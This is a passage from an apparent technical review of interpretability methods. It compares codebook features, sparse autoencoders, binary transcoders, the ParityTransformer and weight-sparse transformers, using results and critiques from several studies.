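*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) tests, in a very different setting, whether vector quantization makes a network readable. It studies IRIS, an agent that learns to predict what will happen next in its environment, as it plays a survival game called Crafter. IRIS turns each game image into several codes from a codebook of 512, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them.

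For each code, the researchers used Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the image regions most closely tied to it. They cut out these regions and compared them using an image-recognition network. If a code stands for water, its cut-outs should all show water and resemble one another.

Most codes did little better on this measure than randomly chosen cut-outs. One frequent code was consistently tied to the numbers in the player's inventory, and a few others matched things such as grass or water. The cut-outs for some codes formed several separate clusters, which suggests that those codes had several meanings. A code's meaning was also not necessarily unique to it. Combinations of codes were only occasionally easier to interpret than single codes.

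The measurements have weaknesses. Eaton and colleagues discarded nine in ten heatmaps because they contained only zeros. The network used to measure similarity was trained on ImageNet photos, so it may work poorly on blocky game graphics. The researchers also did not switch codes by hand to see whether the agent's predictions changed, so a code could have had a consistent effect that the heatmaps did not show.

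Their explanation for the result partly applies to language models. IRIS learns to rebuild the whole image from a combination of codes, and each vector it quantizes already contains information from the whole image. Its training does not reward giving each object its own code. The training of codebook features does not reward one meaning per code either, and attention heads also mix information from many tokens.

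TokFSM avoids much of this difficulty because the machine is in only one state at a time and each codebook has only one active code. The 410-million-parameter model is closer to IRIS in this respect, since it has eight active codes per head and a far more varied task. But it also has many more codes than IRIS and learns to predict text instead of rebuilding an image, so the poor result for IRIS may not fully apply to it.

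The two studies also differ in how their codes were chosen. Eaton and colleagues measured all 477 codes that had a usable heatmap, while the precision figures for the Wikipedia model come only from codes that already looked meaningful. A fair test would use a random sample of the Wikipedia model's active codes.

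## How codebooks differ from sparse autoencoders, and what later tests found

The best-known tool for finding features in a language model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that leaves the model unchanged. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used SAEs to study a one-layer transformer. The paper came out in October 2023, the same month as the codebook features paper, and Alex Tamkin is an author of both.

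### How an SAE works

An SAE takes an activation vector *a* from a frozen model and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of feature directions:

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (a − b) + eᵢ).

Each feature has a direction dᵢ of length 1, an encoder vector wᵢ that detects the feature, and a number eᵢ that sets its threshold. The vector b is an offset common to all inputs. The strength fᵢ is zero when the feature is absent and can otherwise take any positive value. Training minimises the squared error |a − â|² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP block with 512 neurons.

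In the earlier two-dimensional example, the input (3, 4) activated the codes (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the codebook's output was (1, 3). An SAE with the same two directions, scaled to length 1, can rebuild (3, 4) exactly by giving them strengths of 1 and 4.24. If the input doubles, so do the strengths. The SAE can compute these strengths because its encoder vectors can differ from its directions. The encoder vector for the direction (0, 1) would be (−1, 1), which gives zero for anything that lies along (1, 1), so the second direction doesn't affect the first feature's strength. A codebook cannot cancel overlap in this way because it uses the same vector to match the input and to build the output.

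| | Codebook | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | finetuned with the codebooks in place | frozen |
| Strength of a feature | on or off | continuous |
| Choice of active features | highest cosine similarities | dot products plus biases |
| Vectors per feature | one, for detection and output | two, an encoder vector and a direction |
| Biases | none | in encoder and decoder |
| Training goal | next-token prediction and reconstruction | reconstruction with few active features |

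Cosine similarity and dot product can select different codes when the codes differ in length. With k = 1, the codebook in the example would activate (1, 1), which has the closest angle to the input. Ranking by dot product would select the longer code (0, 2), which scores 8 compared with 7 for (1, 1).

The difference in the first row of the table matters most in practice. With an SAE, researchers study the model people already use, while with codebooks they study a finetuned copy, because codebooks work much worse on a frozen network. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

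### Features as points or as directions

Tamkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to two views of what a feature is. In an SAE, a feature is a direction, and the distance along it is meaningful, whereas in a codebook it is a point, a vector of fixed magnitude that is either present or absent. They give three arguments for treating features as points.

A single direction can hold several features. Suppose a later layer computes x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7, where x is the activation's strength along that direction. The first result is the largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. The layer can therefore treat low, medium and high strengths as three unrelated features.

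Trained networks do use sign and size in this way. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) studied small models trained on Python code. One model stored the type of an opening quotation mark in the sign of a number, positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. Another stored how deeply lists were nested in the size of a number, which an attention head then compared with a threshold. SAE feature strengths are never negative, so an SAE would need two features for the two types of quotation mark. One SAE feature could still mix several levels of nesting, however.

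Feature strengths are also hard to interpret. Knowing that a feature's strength is 0.52, or that it is higher than on 90% of inputs, doesn't tell a reader whether the feature is present. A higher strength could mean that the input has more of the property, or only that the network is more certain the property is there.

The third argument is that information can hide in weak activations, which people tend to ignore. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 98% where the feature was strongest and only 25% where it was weakest. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter more because they have larger effects on the model's predictions.

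TopK SAEs, which appeared in 2024, address part of this argument. They keep the k strongest features for each token and set the others to exactly zero, as a codebook does. Information can then be hidden only in the strengths of the active features, but these can still hold a lot. Choosing 8 features from 10,000 takes 91 bits, while storing their strengths at 16 bits each takes 128.

### Objections to points

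A network might use codes 1 and 2 together for happiness and codes 1 and 3 for cars, so that code 1 has no meaning on its own. Tamkin and colleagues argue that choosing codes by cosine similarity is too simple a rule to allow much of this, and that combinations of directions have the same problem. The first argument is not very convincing, because an input that points midway between two codes will often activate both, and finetuning can train the earlier layers to produce such inputs.

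Conversely, one code can stand for several features, as in the later layers of the TokFSM model. The authors suggest using larger codebooks or letting k vary from token to token, but they don't know whether either would solve the problem.

Bricken and colleagues give a reason to expect neurons with more than one meaning even without superposition. In their example, four equally common features are each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to the first two features, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Next-token training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. They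 concluded from this argument and their experiments that changes to a model's architecture could not make all its neurons readable.

A codebook with four codes and k = 1 would avoid the problem in this example, because each feature could have its own code and the loss would be zero. The argument applies when there are more useful distinctions than codes, as is probably true of ordinary text.

The remaining objection is that many properties, such as sentiment, come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern and note that a network could show degree by activating several codes, at one token or at neighbouring ones, or by having separate codes for mild and strong versions. Anyone reading the codes would then have to work out which ones belong to the same scale. The authors also point out that codebook models still predict text well, but the missing gradation may explain some of the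 accuracy most of them lose.

### Removing the strengths from SAEs

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested on-or-off features without changing the language model. They added a step to TopK SAEs that sets every active feature to 1. They did the same with transcoders, which are built like SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. They used two SmolLM2 language models, with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

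To measure interpretability, they had another language model, Llama 3.1, describe each feature from 40 passages that activated it. Llama then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did. In a second version, it judged whether a highlighted token activated the feature. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

In the 135-million-parameter model, binary transcoders scored at least as well as continuous ones for interpretability on highlighted tokens, at every layer and every k tested. But they reconstructed less accurately, and substituting them for the model's original computation worsened its predictions more. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, the continuous transcoders scored slightly higher for interpretability.

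A few very common features caused the reversal. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature exceeded 10%. These common features were mostly unreadable. Suppose nine features score 0.9 and are each active on 1% of tokens, and a tenth scores 0.3 and is active on 50%. The plain average is 0.84, but weighting by how often each feature is active lowers it to 0.39. The plain average matters more for finding a feature to steer with, while the weighted average matters more for reading the model's state at a given token, because the common features are often active there.

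Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations moved into the common features. They don't recommend binary features for most purposes, and they suggest that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove. Their result for the larger model is more favourable, although it comes from a single training run:

| F1 score, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Binary | Continuous |
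|---|---|---|
| Highlighted token, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Highlighted token, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Whole passage, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Whole passage, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

They also ran sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few features are enough to detect a concept such as the language of a text. Binary transcoders did better at three of the four layers tested in the small model. According to the paper's text, they did worse before an extra round of finetuning, but its table shows them ahead at the same three layers both before and after.

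Codebooks might avoid the problem of common features because finetuning lets the language model adapt to on-or-off codes. But the codebook model trained on children's stories also has a few codes that are active extremely often, and Tamkin and colleagues didn't weight any measure of readability by frequency.

Vector quantization can also be applied after a model is trained. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, trained a codebook on activation vectors from a frozen model's last layer and assigned each token to its single nearest code. They then removed the code's direction from the vector and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. On average over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the change was larger than with two standard clustering methods. At 500,000 tokens, the method needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17.5 for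 K-Means clustering. The method groups tokens by meaning, but because it assigns only one code per token, it cannot list the separate features that a vector combines.

### Why a built-in bottleneck appeals

A post hoc method can find patterns that people understand but that the model doesn't use. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. If the standard tests measure what an SAE has learned about the model, these versions should score much worse than normal SAEs.

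On Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, they did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 versus 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing. On causal editing, which is meant to change one fact about a subject without changing the others, they scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

The closest matches on interpretability and editing came from the mildest restriction, which required each feature direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This leaves considerable freedom, because a vector of length 1 can consist of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any learned direction at right angles to it. Fully random directions did worse, with editing scores of 0.57 to 0.62. With random encoder vectors, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues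 present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs recovered almost none of them, despite explaining about two thirds of the variance, while the TopK design recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%. Like TopK, codebooks activate a fixed number of codes per token, so the result is mildly encouraging for codebooks. However, the experiment did not include a codebook, and the artificial features varied in strength, whereas codes are either on or off.

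A built-in bottleneck passes only the selected features to the next part of the network, which must then compute with them. This removes doubt about whether the features belong to the model, although people may still be unable to interpret them.

### The ParityTransformer

Mack and colleagues tested a built-in bottleneck in July 2026 with the ParityTransformer, which they trained from scratch. They placed a bottleneck in front of every MLP block. The two-level version of their 1.3-billion-parameter model works as follows:

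1. It scores each of the 2,048 positions in the activation vector as a feature and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores.
2. Each of these leads to a fixed set of further features. The model scores those and keeps 32.
3. It adds up the 48 features, each multiplied by its score, and rescales the sum to the length of the original vector.

The further features have fixed directions, which the program computes from their index numbers. The entries in each direction are all the same size and differ only in sign. To find an entry's sign, the program compares the feature's number in binary with a stored pattern for that position and counts the places where both have a 1. The entry is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. If the stored pattern is 110, they share a single 1, so the entry is negative. The program therefore doesn't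 need to store or load a large table of vectors. With the patterns that Mack and colleagues chose, any two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.04.

Their working hypothesis is that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will do, because the network can learn to use whatever directions it has. This changes how to interpret the random baselines. Random directions are a problem for an SAE, which is supposed to find the directions that a finished model already uses, but a model that trains with fixed directions can assign meanings to them as it learns.

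Unlike codebooks, the ParityTransformer keeps continuous strengths, so it tests the bottleneck but not the on-or-off codes. It provides some evidence that one direction can hold several features. Positive and negative scores for the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, and Mack and colleagues counted them as two features in their interpretability tests.

They estimate that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary transformer of similar ability. The two-level model needed 6.7 times as many tokens and took 1.22 times as long per token, or about 8 times as long overall. The same calculation for their 200-million-parameter model gives about 14, so the upper end of the range may come from the smaller model.

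An ordinary TopK bottleneck learns and stores all its directions, as a codebook does. In the large model, it more than tripled the time per token and raised the parameter count from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion. A larger, three-level version didn't fit in memory on the hardware used.

Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer with SAEs trained on an ordinary transformer that had about the same next-token loss. The ParityTransformer scored 0.802 on sparse probing, slightly above the two SAE designs at 0.786 and 0.769. It also had almost no feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature stays off when it should be active because a more specific feature activates instead. It did worse on automated interpretability, scoring 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891 for the SAEs.

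The ParityTransformer also did better than the SAE at steering, but both methods were weak. An AI judge rated how strongly the target concept was present from 0 to 2, where 0.5 meant very subtle hints. The best average was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the SAE. The ParityTransformer's text also stayed more fluent as the steering became stronger. Mack and colleagues steered the ParityTransformer at every layer and the SAE model at only one, because each method worked best that way.

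The causal editing tests involved changing a few features to make the model give a different answer, such as "he" instead of "she" after a sentence about a nurse. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits in all three tasks, but the comparison may have favoured it because a single edit could replace one of its features with another, while an SAE needed two edits, to switch the old feature off and the new one on.

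The choice of layer may have mattered even more. For the pronoun task, Mack and colleagues edited the ordinary transformer at layer 1 and the ParityTransformer at layer 6. They chose these layers by replacing activations at every token, but made the edits only at the last token. At layer 1, attention may not yet have carried much information about the nurse to that token, which would leave the SAE little to edit.

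### Making the weights sparse

Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code with sparse connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

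They understood the list-nesting circuit well enough to predict an error. The circuit measures depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail to close brackets correctly on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. On-or-off codes might have hidden this weakness, because it comes from a continuous value gradually fading.

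This approach takes much more computation than the ParityTransformer. Mack and colleagues cite an estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues have not yet scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. But people may be able to interpret the weights themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model from the family that Tamkin and colleagues used.
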